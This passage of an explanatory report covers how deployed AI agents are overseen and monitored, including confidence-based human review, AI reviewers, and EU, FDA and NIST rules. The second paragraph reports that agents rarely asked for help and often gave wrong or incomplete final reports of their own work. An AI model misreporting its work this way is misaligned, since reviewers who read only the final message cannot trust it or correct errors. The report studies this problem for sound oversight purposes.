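It costs less to have staff review only the decisions about which the assistant is least confident. This works only if the assistant tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If its confidence is unrelated to its errors, staff who review the least confident 20% of decisions will see about 20% of the errors. On τ-bench, confidence was of real use for choosing which decisions to review only with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, and the benefit was modest.

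Agents rarely ask for help either. Wan and colleagues examined 219 failed runs on the 20-job chains, excluding the software with the most disputed tasks. The agent asked for clarification or reported that it was stuck in only seven of them. In 169 of the others, it did the work correctly but reported a wrong or incomplete result. Most of these came from two of the simulated worlds, so the exact share may not hold elsewhere, but in these failed runs the final message, which may be all a reviewer reads, was the part most likely to be wrong.

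AI reviewers are not yet a substitute. Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models to find the first mistake in a run, and the best scores were 27% in software engineering and 32% in computer use. A small model they trained for the purpose did better. When it picked the best of several runs by the same agent, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of computer tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on software problems. Picking the best run requires several complete runs per task, so the airline would have to run the agent in a copy of its booking system.

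### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets reliability duties for "high-risk" systems, such as credit scoring and many medical devices. An airline's refund assistant would probably fall outside that category. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life, but it sets no numerical threshold. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Systems that keep learning after release also need protection against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become training data.

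Article 14 requires human oversight, and providers must design their systems so that overseers can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. Article 72 requires providers to monitor each system for as long as it is in use by collecting and analysing performance data.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices.

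In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many medical AI tools as devices, and a significant change to a device normally requires a new submission. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get certain changes approved in advance. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can, for example, retrain its model on newer patients and release the new version without another submission, provided that it passes the tests in the plan. This addresses drift by allowing retraining, and harmful updates by requiring the manufacturer to set the pass mark before it sees the new model's results.

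The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises three NIST workshops and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, security, compliance, and wider effects on society. Practitioners said they had no trusted standards for any of these areas. The obstacles included detecting drift, agreeing on a baseline for measuring it, and getting correct answers to check live output against. The paper documents these problems but does not set thresholds or prescribe methods.

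NIST has also drafted practices for testing before release, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on them until 31 March 2026. The Princeton researchers responded that the draft concentrated on capability, although NIST's own risk framework treats "valid and reliable" as the basis of trustworthy AI. They asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to add tests with reworded inputs and simulated faults. In August, NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework that organisations can adapt to their own applications to assess the effects of AI systems in real use.
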